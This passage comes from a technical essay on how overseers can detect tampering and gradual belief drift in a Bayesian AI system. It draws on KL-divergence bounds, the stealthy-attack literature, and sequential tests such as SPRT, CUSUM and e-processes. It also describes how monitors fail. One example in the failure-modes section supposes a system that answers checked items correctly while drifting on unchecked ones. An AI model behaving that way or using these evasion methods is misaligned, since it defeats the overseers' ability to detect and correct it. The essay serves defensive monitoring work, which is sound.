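When someone has altered the observations themselves, overseers can check the record for tampering without relying on human judgment. They can do this best if they know exactly how an unaltered record would be distributed. Let B be the KL divergence of the whole altered record's distribution from that of the unaltered record. B is the average evidence of tampering in an altered record, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep it small.

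A limit on B also limits how far the attacker can push the system's belief. Let w be the spread of the log-likelihood ratio for one clean observation. Assume that clean observations are independent and that the ratio is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation w. Then the change in the average total of n log-likelihood ratios satisfies:

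expected movement ≤ w√(2nB)

The proof starts from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, a standard result about KL divergence. For any positive number λ, it gives

λ × movement ≤ B + ln E[exp(λ × (total − its clean mean))]

where E is an average over clean records. The sub-Gaussian assumption caps the last term at λ²nw²/2. Dividing both sides by λ leaves B/λ + λnw²/2 on the right, and the value of λ that makes this smallest turns it into w√(2nB).

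So for a fixed B, the movement grows with the square root of n, as the hidden gap did when the human reference was noisy. The bound is simpler if both hypotheses predict normally distributed measurements with the same variance, because w² is then exactly twice the honest evidence rate. If E now stands for the total honest evidence in the record, the bound becomes 2√(E × B), which is less than E whenever E is more than 4B. An attacker with a budget of B nats can therefore cancel at most 4B nats of honest evidence.

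The 55% coin shows where the factor of four comes from. To cancel the evidence for 55% over 45%, the attacker must make the record look like tosses of a fair coin. An observer who knows the true rate then gets 0.005 nats of evidence for tampering from each toss, a quarter of the 0.020 nats of honest evidence the attacker removed. The next table uses the normal approximation and the best possible test, again with a 5% false-alarm rate.

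| Honest evidence cancelled (nats) | Tosses of the 55% coin | KL budget B (nats) | Chance that the best test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.125 | 13% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 4.6 | 229 | 1.15 | 45% |
| 18 | 897 | 4.5 | 91% |
| 50 | 2,491 | 12.5 | 99.96% |

An attacker who cancels enough evidence to hold a belief at 50% when it should have reached 99% has roughly even odds of escaping discovery. Cancelling 50 nats of evidence without being discovered is practically impossible. The overseers are in a much better position than they were earlier, although this position has two serious limits.

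Anyone who knows that the clean coin lands heads 55% of the time already knows that hypothesis A is right and doesn't need the system. The bound is therefore most useful for test records that the overseers generated themselves, or for measurements whose normal behaviour they know while the question put to the system is still open. It also covers only changes to the observations. If the system uses a likelihood of 0.51 instead of 0.50, the record is intact and B is zero, but the belief gap grows by 0.02 nats per observation. No test on the observations alone can find that error, however long the record. Finding it requires comparing the system's likelihoods with the human's or with another reference for what they should be.

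### When the clean distribution is only roughly known

Radio engineers have studied detection with an uncertain reference. A receiver can detect whether a channel is in use by measuring the total power on it, but this requires an estimate of how much of that power is noise. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) describes the resulting limit, known as the SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall. If the noise power is known only to within a range, the receiver can't reach its target accuracy for signals below a certain strength, no matter how long it measures. Calibration errors, thermal noise and changes in amplifier gain all widen the range.

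*BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same reasoning to electrical recordings of the brain. It gives the critical signal-to-noise ratio as ρ − 1/ρ, where the noise power may be anywhere from 1/ρ to ρ times its nominal value. A channel with no signal and noise at the top of this range can have the same total power as a channel with a signal and noise at the bottom. With ρ = 1.1, a signal with less than about 19% of the nominal noise power can go undetected however long the receiver averages, because averaging gives a more precise figure for the total power but doesn't show how much of it is noise.

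Detecting belief drift has the same kind of limit. Suppose overseers know only that the clean coin lands heads between 54% and 56% of the time, and the actual rate is 55%. An attacker who lowers the rate to 54% removes about 0.004 nats per toss from the evidence for A, but the overseers have no grounds for an alarm because a clean coin could also produce a record with 54% heads. The loss grows to 40 nats after 10,000 tosses and 4,000 nats after a million, and the longer record gives the overseers no more reason for suspicion.

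The people who check the system may weigh evidence slightly differently, on average, from the person whose belief the system is supposed to match. Their instructions may lean one way, or they may all overrate vivid reports. If this could shift their average by up to 0.02 nats, no number of comparisons can distinguish a 0.02-nat shift in the system from a difference in the checkers. With a scatter of 0.3 nats, the random error in the average falls to 0.02 nats after 225 comparisons. Beyond that, uncertainty about the checkers' average matters more than their scatter, so more comparisons of the same kind help less and less.

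Most real oversight probably falls into this category, since nobody knows a human's likelihoods or the distribution of an honest record exactly. The square-root argument then holds only until the tolerance dominates, after which the hidden gap can grow in proportion to n. If the tolerance exceeds the honest evidence rate, that gap can reverse the system's conclusion.

### How control engineers define a stealthy attack

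Control engineering, which deals with systems such as power grids, drones and chemical plants, has the most developed literature on tampering that stays hidden over a long run of measurements. In these systems, a controller reads sensors and adjusts the machinery, while a detector checks the readings for signs of interference. Many earlier studies classed an attack as stealthy if it evaded one particular type of detector, which left open whether a better detector would have caught it.

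*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealthiness in a way that doesn't depend on the detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector is ever more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than without it. A weaker condition, ε-stealthiness, concerns detectors whose chance of missing the attack stays below a fixed limit. An attack is ε-stealthy if every such detector's false-alarm probability falls no faster than about e^(−εk) after k measurements. The paper relates this condition to the KL divergence per measurement between the attacked and normal readings.

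The link comes from the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which concerns telling two distributions apart. If a detector must keep its chance of missing the attack below a fixed limit, the lowest false-alarm probability it can reach after k measurements shrinks roughly as e^(−kD), where D is the KL divergence per measurement. During an attack, each measurement adds D nats of evidence for the attack on average, so the detector typically has about kD nats after k measurements. Honest data can also produce that much evidence by chance, but with probability at most e^(−kD). When the 55% coin has been made to look fair, D is 0.005 nats. By the lemma's estimate, which applies to long records, the false-alarm probability falls to one in a million after about 2,750 tosses.

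Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, object that this definition is too loose. It lets the total KL divergence grow with every measurement, so a detector that waits long enough may find an attack that counts as stealthy. A fixed allowance per observation also makes B, and therefore the bound on the movement of beliefs, grow in proportion to n. In the Gaussian case, an allowance of a quarter of the honest evidence rate is enough to cancel all the honest evidence. For the coin that is 0.005 nats per toss, so the detector has 50 nats of evidence for tampering after 10,000 tosses.

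An attack is ε-stealthy if, at any moment, no detector's chance of catching it exceeds that detector's chance of a false alarm by more than ε. An attack meets this definition if the total KL divergence never rises above ln[1/(1 − ε²)]. If ε is 0.1, that limit is about 0.01 nats for the whole run, which by the 4B rule cancels only 0.04 nats of honest evidence.

An attack can do harm even when the KL divergence is zero. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, consider a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a changing quantity by correcting its predictions with each new measurement. The corrections are normally distributed around zero, so reversing the sign of every one leaves their distribution unchanged. No detector that sees only the corrections can detect the reversal, but the filter now moves away from the truth whenever it should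 move towards it. Suppose the quantity keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, and the random disturbances and the measurement errors both have a variance of one. By the paper's formula, the variance of the filter's error then rises about elevenfold.

Similarly, swapping two patients' test results leaves the hospital's overall statistics unchanged, but both diagnoses may be wrong. The bound w√(2nB) limits how far tampering can move the system's average conclusion over many possible records. It doesn't guarantee that the conclusion fits the facts of any one case, so overseers also need to check some observations against the things they describe.

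An attacker may also want to make the evidence less informative without biasing it in any direction. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) studies several attackers who each add random noise to a single measurement. Together they try to reduce the information the measurements carry about the system's state while keeping the KL divergence from normal readings small. Because the added noises are independent, the attackers don't have to communicate during the attack. In a Bayesian system, such noise would lower the honest evidence rate, so a smaller shift would be enough to reverse a conclusion.

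### Short records

KL divergence is a convenient measure of stealth because it adds up over many measurements. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, justify it partly by the Chernoff-Stein lemma and partly by two inequalities that hold for a record of any length. If the KL divergence over the whole record is at most B nats, any detector's probabilities of a false alarm and a miss sum to at least 1 − √(B/2), and also to at least ½e^(−B). Random guessing gives a sum of one. When B is 0.5, even the best detector has a sum of at least 0.5.

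Patil and colleagues warn that KL divergence may still be the wrong measure when the record is short. The lemma applies as the record grows without limit, and it omits a correction that grows with the square root of the record's length. After 900 tosses of the coin that tampering has made to look fair, the total divergence is 4.5 nats, so the lemma's main term gives a false-alarm probability of around e^(−4.5), or 1%. By the normal approximation, the best test that misses the attack 5% of the time has a false-alarm probability of about 9%.

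Two attacks with the same divergence can also differ in how easy they are to catch. Suppose one attack slightly shifts the mean of every normally distributed measurement, while the other raises the frequency of a one-in-a-million reading to 1%. Both can have a divergence of 0.082 nats per measurement. After ten measurements, the best detector with a 5% false-alarm probability catches the small shifts 36% of the time and the rare reading 14% of the time. But if the false-alarm probability must be at most 1 in 100,000, the best detector catches the small shifts about 0.1% of the time and the rare reading about 10% of the time.

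So a KL limit is a good guide to what overseers will eventually find, but not to what they'll find in the first few dozen observations. For a short record, calculating the detection and false-alarm probabilities directly, or simulating them, works better.

### Unlimited error at near-zero visibility

In the Gaussian case, a total budget of 0.01 nats barely affects a Bayesian running sum. In some physical systems, it can be enough to cause an error of any size. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, prove this under the following conditions:

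- The attacker can alter every sensor reading, and knows the plant's equations, its true state and the controller's commands. (The plant is the machinery under control.)
- The plant is unstable by itself. Two copies that start almost identically, and receive the same commands and disturbances, can end up arbitrarily far apart.
- The plant and controller together are stable. Two copies that start differently but experience the same disturbances and sensor noise converge exponentially fast.
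- The disturbances or the sensor readings contain random noise. Without any noise, even the smallest alteration could give the attack away.

An inverted pendulum with a working controller fits this description. During the attack, the controller receives readings from a fictitious plant that starts in a very slightly different state from the real one. The controller stabilises the fictitious plant, which soon behaves almost exactly as the real one would have without the attack. The real plant receives commands meant for the fictitious one, so nothing corrects the small initial difference between them, and the instability magnifies it.

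Each step adds less evidence of tampering as the fictitious plant settles, so the total stays finite however long the attack lasts. The bound on that total is proportional to the square of the initial difference. If the difference grows by 10% per step, it is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. At that rate, halving the initial difference cuts the bound to a quarter and delays the damage by only about seven steps. The controller's estimate of the plant's state also converges to what it would have been without the attack, so an operator watching it sees nothing unusual.

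The guarantee weakens when the attacker has to estimate the plant's state. Khazraei and Pajic show that, under somewhat stronger stability conditions, the error can still grow without limit. However, their upper bound on the total KL divergence then also grows at every step, so it no longer guarantees that detection stays near chance over a long run. In simulations of a pole balanced on a moving cart, more accurate estimates made the attack harder to detect. An attack based on a simplified linear model of the cart and pole became easier to detect once the pole tilted too far for the model to be accurate. At 23 degrees, the alarm rate was almost ten times the normal false alarm rate. In another simulation, altered readings moved a hovering drone about 20 metres off position in 50 seconds.

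In a linear system, the attacker needs to control only the sensors that measure one of the unstable directions of motion. This suggests that defenders should have at least one trustworthy sensor for each unstable direction.

A Bayesian running sum on a fixed record doesn't have the instability these results require, because an initial difference in log-odds stays the same size however long the record is. That could change if the system's beliefs influence what it observes next. For example, a system that leans towards A might look for more documents from sources that support A, so two copies with slightly different beliefs would read different records and their beliefs would move further apart. Khazraei and Pajic don't study such systems, and their theorem would apply only if its other conditions also held. A test for drift in such a system should include some observations the system did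 not choose.

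## Testing for drift across many observations

A shift that is too small to see on one item can still show up in a total. A test for drift therefore adds up the differences between the system and a reference until they are too large to be chance. Overseers can run one in five steps:

1. Choose a reference for how the system should weigh each item.
2. Record the signed difference between the system and the reference on each item.
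3. Add up the differences by a rule chosen in advance.
4. Set an acceptable rate of false alarms.
5. Decide when to stop.

### The reference and the signed difference

Overseers can test for drift most directly by comparing the system's judgements with a person's on a random sample of the items it has processed. This measures agreement with the human, which is what the overseers care about, but human judgements are noisy and expensive. Items with known answers avoid the noise. If overseers simulate measurements from a process they control, they can calculate the correct log-likelihood ratio exactly and detect a shift of 0.02 nats on a single item. However, a system that weighs simulated items correctly may still weigh real ones wrongly. Later outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted, come from real cases and need no judges, but overseers have to wait for them. They also test whether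 the system is right about the world, so a system can pass and still disagree with the human, who may be wrong.

When people supply the reference, they should judge each item without seeing the system's figure. The overseers then subtract the human's log-likelihood ratio from the system's and keep the sign. If human judgements scatter by 0.3 nats, as in the earlier example, a steady shift of 0.02 nats moves the signed average of the differences by the full 0.02 nats but raises their average size by only 0.0005 nats.

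The tests below turn each difference, d, into evidence about the system. If the differences are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the evidence for a shift of s over no shift is:

z = (s/σ²) × (d − s/2)

With s = 0.02 and σ = 0.3, z averages +0.0022 nats per item if the shift is real and −0.0022 if there is none. A real shift widens the belief gap by 0.02 nats per item, nine times as fast as the evidence for the shift accumulates.

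### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Let a be the acceptable chance of a false alarm and b the acceptable chance of missing a real shift. The overseers add up z item by item, and:

- conclude that there is a shift if the total reaches ln[(1 − b)/a]
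- conclude that there is none if it falls to ln[b/(1 − a)]
- otherwise judge another item.

If both error rates are 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94 nats. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test takes about 1,190 items on average, whether or not the shift is real. A test with the same error rates but a fixed sample size needs about 2,435. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer items on average than the sequential test, under either hypothesis.

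The proof covers only the two values in the test, here 0 and 0.02. If the true shift is 0.01, z averages zero, and the test takes about 1,950 items and is equally likely to give either result. If the true shift is 0.005, the test reports no shift about four times in five, although such a shift adds 50 nats over 10,000 items. Overseers should therefore set s to the smallest shift that would matter over the longest record they expect.

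The SPRT is best for a question that can be settled once, such as whether a finished system has a bias. It can't detect later changes, because it stops when it reaches a decision.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting a continuous process, uses the same z but never concludes that all is well. The running sum C starts at zero, and after each item:

new C = max(0, old C + z)

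The overseers raise an alarm when C passes a threshold, h. C is reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a long spell without drift can't build up a large negative total that a later shift would first have to cancel. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that C is the evidence for a shift that began at whichever past item makes that evidence strongest. The calculation needs only one stored number. To catch shifts in both directions, overseers run a second sum with the signs of the differences reversed.

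George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay for a given average time to a false alarm, as Ram and Ramdas (2026) recount in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. His result requires exact knowledge of the distributions before and after the change.

A simple way to choose the threshold h is from the average number of items before a false alarm, which exceeds e^h. For one false alarm per 10,000 items, this gives 9.2 nats. Dividing 9.2 by 0.0022 suggests that a real shift sets off the alarm after about 4,150 items, when the belief gap is about 83 nats.

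This is much too pessimistic, because e^h is only a lower bound and a very loose one when the shift is small. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a better approximation by David Siegmund. Write D for the average evidence per item, s²/2σ², and H for h + 1.166 s/σ. Then:

average items before a false alarm ≈ (e^H − H − 1)/D

average items before a real shift sets off the alarm ≈ (e^(−H) + H − 1)/D

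A threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm per 4.8 million items. A threshold of 3.2 is enough for one per 10,000, and the alarm then comes after about 1,040 items, when the gap is about 21 nats. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small shifts.

Cutting false alarms to one per 100,000 items raises the delay to about 2,000 items and the gap to 40 nats. No method can avoid this kind of trade-off. Ram and Ramdas prove that, when false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay can't be much shorter than the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm divided by the KL divergence from the distribution after the change to the nearest one that counts as normal. Suppose the overseers accept average differences of up to 0.01 nats as normal. A shift of 0.02 is then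 only half as far from normal as before, so the evidence per item falls to a quarter and the bound on the delay quadruples. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) similarly concludes that a detector can find any fixed difference in the mean, but that the delay grows as the difference approaches the edge of the normal range.

CUSUM also depends on a good estimate of σ. If the human judgements scatter by 0.45 nats instead of the assumed 0.3, the threshold of 3.2 produces a false alarm about every 1,900 items. A pilot study in which people judge the same items twice gives a first estimate of σ. When the size of the shift is unknown, overseers can run several CUSUMs set for different sizes, or use an adaptive version that estimates the shift from recent items.

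### The human-judgement budget

The system becomes certain long before a belief gap reaches 21 nats. The running example reaches 99% at 230 items, so the overseers need a less noisy reference to get an alarm by then. They can produce one by averaging several independent judgements of each item, since averaging m judgements divides the scatter by √m. The table uses Siegmund's approximation and allows one false alarm per 10,000 items.

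| Judgements per item | Threshold (nats) | Items before the alarm | Belief gap (nats) | Judgements before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,040 | 21 | 1,040 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 400 | 8.0 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 5.1 | 217 | 4.3 | 1,950 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 96 | 1.9 | 2,400 |

Nine judgements per item are enough, whereas the threshold of 9.2 would have required 18. The main burden is monitoring while nothing is wrong. At nine judgements per item, 10,000 items take 90,000 judgements, or 3,000 hours at two minutes each. Overseers who can make only one judgement for every tenth item will wait about 10,400 items for the alarm, by which time the gap will have reached 208 nats.

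The figures in the table also hold only if the judges' errors are independent. If the errors of any two judges on the same item have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the same passages confuse them both, nine judges reduce the noise only as much as five independent ones would. Matching nine independent judges would take 81 judges with this correlation.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. Giving them some items with known answers can expose it if they make the same error on those items.

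This is a strong reason to look for a fixed bias before deployment. A bias present from the start will also be present in a trial, where the SPRT can find a shift of 0.02 nats after about 1,190 judgements on average and the growing gap harms nobody. Monitoring after deployment can then focus on possible changes, such as a retrained model, a new source of documents or a new attacker. Smaller biases are still hard to find, since a shift of 0.005 nats takes 16 times as many judgements, around 19,000.

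### Bets against "no drift"

Overseers will want to check results as they come in, but repeated checking can raise the false alarm rate of an ordinary significance test. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that testing a stable model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. E-processes allow constant checking without this increase in false alarms.

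The overseers can test for drift by betting against the claim that there is none. They start with one unit of imaginary money and stake all of it on each new difference, on terms that would be fair or unfavorable to them if there were no drift. Each bet multiplies their money by a factor called an e-value, which must average at most one when there is no drift. Their wealth is the product of the e-values so far, and if it grows large, that is evidence that the system has drifted.

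Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often this happens by luck:

probability that wealth ever reaches 1/a ≤ a

Suppose the overseers stop betting as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Since no bet is favourable, their average wealth can't exceed the one unit they started with. If they reach 20 with probability p, then 20p can't exceed one, so p is at most 5%. This limit holds however long they continue, however often they look, and whatever makes them stop.

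With normally distributed differences, one suitable e-value is exp(λd − λ²σ²/2), where λ controls the size of the bet. If λ is s/σ², the logarithm of the wealth equals the sum of the z values. In the running example, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,350 items on average. Like the SPRT, this bet is designed for one size of shift, and the wealth tends to shrink if the true shift is less than half that size.

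Overseers can avoid choosing a size by dividing their initial stake among many values of λ. If the division follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and S is the sum of the first n differences, then:

wealth = exp{τ²S² / [2(1 + nσ²τ²)]} / √(1 + nσ²τ²)

With τ set to 0.22, a typical record reaches a wealth of 20 after about 2,070 items if the shift is 0.02, and after about 9,000 if the shift is 0.01. The same bet works for shifts in the opposite direction.

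Overseers can also use these bets to estimate the shift. They bet against every possible value of the average difference and keep the values for which the wealth has stayed below 20. The resulting range, called a confidence sequence, has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment simultaneously. After 2,025 items, it is the observed average plus or minus 0.020 nats. An ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only if overseers look once, would be plus or minus 0.013 nats.

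E-processes also don't need to assume a normal distribution. If each difference d is between −1 and 1 nat and has mean zero given what came before, then 1 + λd is a fair bet for any λ between −1 and 1.

A single e-process is slow to detect a shift that begins late. After 5,000 items without drift, the bet built for a shift of 0.02 will typically have lost 11 nats of log-wealth. A shift that begins then will take about 6,300 more items to detect, by which time the gap is 127 nats. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every item. Adding up the wealth of all the bets gives a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a 1960s alternative to CUSUM, and taking the largest gives a version of CUSUM. These methods control the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one. Controlling that chance is stricter, and the detection delay then typically grows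 with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Overseers can test a system's calibration if its forecasts later come true or fail. A system is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, built e-values to test calibration and tried them on weather forecasts. These tests can be checked continuously, and in simulations they were competitive with existing methods that can't be.

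Late outcomes complicate the betting. If a system forecasts a year ahead every month, overseers have to place eleven more bets before they learn the result of the first. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the e-values is then no longer valid, and describes two remedies, a stricter stopping rule and a correction to each e-value. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses a higher threshold for forecasts k steps ahead, 2.718 × ln(k)/a, where a is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For k = 12 and a = 5%, the threshold rises from 20 to about 135.

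Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates two kinds of miscalibration in models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. The starting point is a standard formula:

true log-odds = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

A calibrated model has an intercept of zero and a slope of one. The intercept and slope correspond to different causes of belief drift. If small shifts add 5 nats to the log-odds in every case, the intercept is −5 and the slope stays at one. If a system starts from even odds and counts every piece of evidence twice, the slope is 0.5 and the intercept stays at zero.

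Xu's slope test uses only which loans borrowers repaid early, given how many they repaid early that month. Adding the same amount to every loan's log-odds doesn't change which loans are most likely to be repaid early, so the intercept doesn't affect the test. A second test uses the monthly counts to track the intercept. On American mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, the intercept test crossed its threshold in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The slope test, which checks for a slope below a set limit, never crossed its threshold for either model, so on its own it would have given no warning that the predicted level was wrong.

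### A bias that a Kalman filter absorbed

In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) study attacks that add a steady bias to the sensor readings of a Kalman filter, the tracking algorithm from the stealth literature above. Such a bias is the closest engineering equivalent of a constant per-observation shift. The residual is the difference between the filter's prediction and the actual reading, and the gain is the fraction of the residual that the filter uses to correct its estimate.

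The simulated system is a building with six rooms and five temperature sensors. The attacker adds a constant amount to the readings of three sensors, choosing the combination that produces a given error in the estimated temperatures while keeping the KL divergence between attacked and normal residuals as small as possible. At each step, the ordinary check squares the residuals, weights them by their usual variation, and raises an alarm if the result is too large. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% per step.

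This check gave an alarm when the attack began, but its value soon fell back below the threshold and stayed there, even though the temperature estimates remained wrong. A random bias with the same effect on the estimates kept the value above the threshold. Under the attacker's bias, the filter gradually moves its estimate until its predictions agree better with the false readings, so the residual shrinks as the error in the estimate grows. The attacker chooses the bias that leaves the smallest residual after this adjustment.

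Dong and Teixeira kept the same check but changed the gain, looking for the one that makes the least detectable attack as detectable as possible, measured by KL divergence. The Kalman filter's own gain is best when an attack begins, but other gains are better one step later and in the long run. With the redesigned filters, the check stayed above its threshold under the worst attacks on them.

In another simulation the attacker controlled four sensors and introduced the bias slowly. At each step the bias grew by 1% of the amount remaining to its full size. With the false-alarm rate again at 0.5%, the average detection delay was 43.7 steps for the Kalman filter, 29.2 for the filter designed for the step after the attack begins, and 25.0 for the one designed for the long run. By then the bias had reached roughly 36%, 25% and 22% of its full size, respectively.

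The redesigned filters were more sensitive to errors in the model of the building. When the researchers changed the model's parameters by 20%, the false-alarm rate rose to 4% for the Kalman filter and to 8% for the long-run design. All three filters still tested each step separately. One competing detector, which pooled the residuals over a window, eventually detected the attack with high probability but took longer. None of the detectors in the comparison was a CUSUM, so the study does not show how much of the improvement accumulation alone would have achieved. Accumulation would not help in systems where a bias stops affecting the residual but continues to do damage.

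### How the tests fail

A drift test with a constantly updated baseline can hide a bias by adjusting to it, as the Kalman filter did. Suppose overseers compare each new difference with the average of the last 1,000, and the shift rises evenly from zero to 0.02 nats over 10,000 items. The rolling average lags by only about 500 items, so the shift never appears larger than about 0.001 nats, even though the belief gap reaches 100 nats.

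Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, has a version of this problem. For each forecast, it records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution, then ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A bias present from the first forecast never causes an alarm, because it is part of the baseline. After a change, the new positions join the comparison set and the signal fades. In simulations with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it, PITMonitor detected 96.2% of changes, with false alarms in 3.8% of runs. Detection took an average of 77 observations for a sudden change that affected all the data, and 1,919 for one that began in part of the data and spread in stages.

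*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) and the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) both describe methods for cases where the normal level is unknown. These methods can detect a change in the level but not a bias that was always there. The safest approach is to also run a second test with a frozen baseline. If that test raises an alarm and the one with a rolling baseline doesn't, the rolling baseline has probably shifted with the drift.

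A test can also miss drift by comparing the wrong pair of hypotheses. Suppose overseers check how the system weighs A against B, but the system overstates the log-likelihood of every observation under a third hypothesis, C, by 0.02 nats. The differences they record average zero, while C gains 200 nats relative to both A and B over 10,000 observations. The sign of this failure is that the system's beliefs shift although no test detects drift. To prevent it, overseers can record the differences for every serious rival against one common hypothesis.

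The wrong assumptions can also produce a misleading alarm. When Xu estimated the slope each month while holding the intercept fixed, the estimates had a correlation of −0.96 with the intercept. The correlation was the same in simulated data whose slope never changed. Someone relying on those estimates would have mistaken a change in the overall level for a change in how the model weighs evidence.

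If the system, or someone attacking it, can predict which items will be checked, the sample is no longer a reliable test for drift. For example, if overseers check every tenth item, a system could weigh those items correctly and shift each of the others by 0.02 nats. Over 10,000 items it would drift by 180 nats, while the differences measured on the checked items would still average zero. The system should therefore record each log-likelihood ratio when it uses it, and the overseers should choose their random sample only afterwards. They can also confirm that the recorded ratios add up to the change in the system's log-odds. If a surprise sample of the unchecked items gives a different average from the regular sample, that is a clear sign that the system is treating the two groups differently.

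A shift that varies over time can cancel out in the total. If the system overrates A by 0.02 nats per item for 5,000 items and underrates it by the same amount for the next 5,000, the gap reaches 100 nats halfway through and returns to zero by the end. A single check at the end would miss this, but a CUSUM would normally raise an alarm in the first half. A shift that reverses every 200 items is harder to detect because the gap never exceeds 4 nats and the running sum rarely has time to reach its threshold. A gap of 4 nats can still move a belief from 50% to 98% just as someone acts on it. Farran also warns that PITMonitor may miss brief or quickly reversing changes, and suggests pairing it with a faster test that has weaker guarantees against false alarms.

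Opposite errors on different kinds of item can cancel in the same way. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* recommends plotting the e-values over time, because a rising curve shows a period of miscalibration even when the overall record looks sound. Overseers can also plot each source and topic separately, but every extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. With twenty e-processes, for example, each needs a threshold of 400 instead of 20 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

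## Finding out what caused a gap between system and human

An alarm from a drift test shows that the system and the human weigh evidence differently, but not why or which of them is wrong. People make systematic errors when they weigh evidence, and some are as large as the shifts overseers are looking for. Two careful reasoners can also study the same record honestly and never agree. Overseers who treat every gap as tampering will therefore sometimes alter a system that was right.

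### How people weigh weak and strong evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) measured how far people move their beliefs after seeing a single piece of evidence. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more spades than diamonds and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, the researchers varied the correct amount of evidence in one card from 0.02 to 3 nats.

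Almost everyone moved in the right direction. On average, though, they moved too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence, and this curve fitted their answers well:

perceived evidence = 0.88 × (correct evidence)^0.76

| Correct evidence (nats) | Perceived evidence (nats) | Perceived ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.045 | 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
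| 3.00 | 2.03 | 0.68 |

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way a card points but have only a rough idea of how strongly, so they pull their estimate towards a moderate strength. In a survey covering 21 earlier papers, no experiment with a single card of this kind had used one that carried less than about 0.4 nats of evidence, which may explain why psychologists had long believed that people mostly under-react.

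The pattern also held outside card games. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, which reveal little about the result, and under-reacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much when the outcome was far off, but about the right amount or too little when it was close.

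When each observation is weak evidence, this predicts a large gap even if the system has no fault. If each observation is worth 0.02 nats and the human treats it as worth 0.045, the per-observation shift is −0.025 nats, slightly larger than the shift in the running example. After 230 observations in favour of A, an exact Bayesian has accumulated 4.6 nats, while the human's judgements add up to 10.4.

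When a record mixes weak and strong evidence, the system and the human can favor opposite hypotheses. For example, suppose 100 observations each favor A by 0.02 nats and one favors B by 3 nats. The correct total is −1 nat, which gives A a probability of 27% from even odds. The human's figures add up to about +2.5 nats, or 92%. Both calculations extrapolate from an experiment in which people answered about one card at a time and never had to add up a hundred.

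### People who doubt large samples

When people judge a large sample as a whole, they tend to err in the other direction. In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how the share of heads would vary if someone tossed a fair coin 10, 100 or 1,000 times. For all three, the median answers gave about a one in five chance that the share would fall between 45% and 55%, and about a one in twenty chance that it would fall between 75% and 85%. Those answers are roughly right for 10 tosses, but with 1,000 the share is almost certain to fall between 45% and 55%.

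Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2013), in *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*, turn this into a model. Their doubter knows that a coin lands heads at rate θ but reasons as if each sample had its own rate, drawn from a spread of values with mean θ. On a single toss, the doubter's predictions are the same as a Bayesian's. In a very large sample, the evidence depends only on how well each hypothesis's spread of rates covers the observed share of heads, x:

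doubter's evidence for A over B → ln[f(x | A)/f(x | B)]

Here f is the density that the doubter assigns to a rate of x. The expression doesn't contain the number of tosses, so the doubter stays uncertain and the prior keeps mattering however long the record grows.

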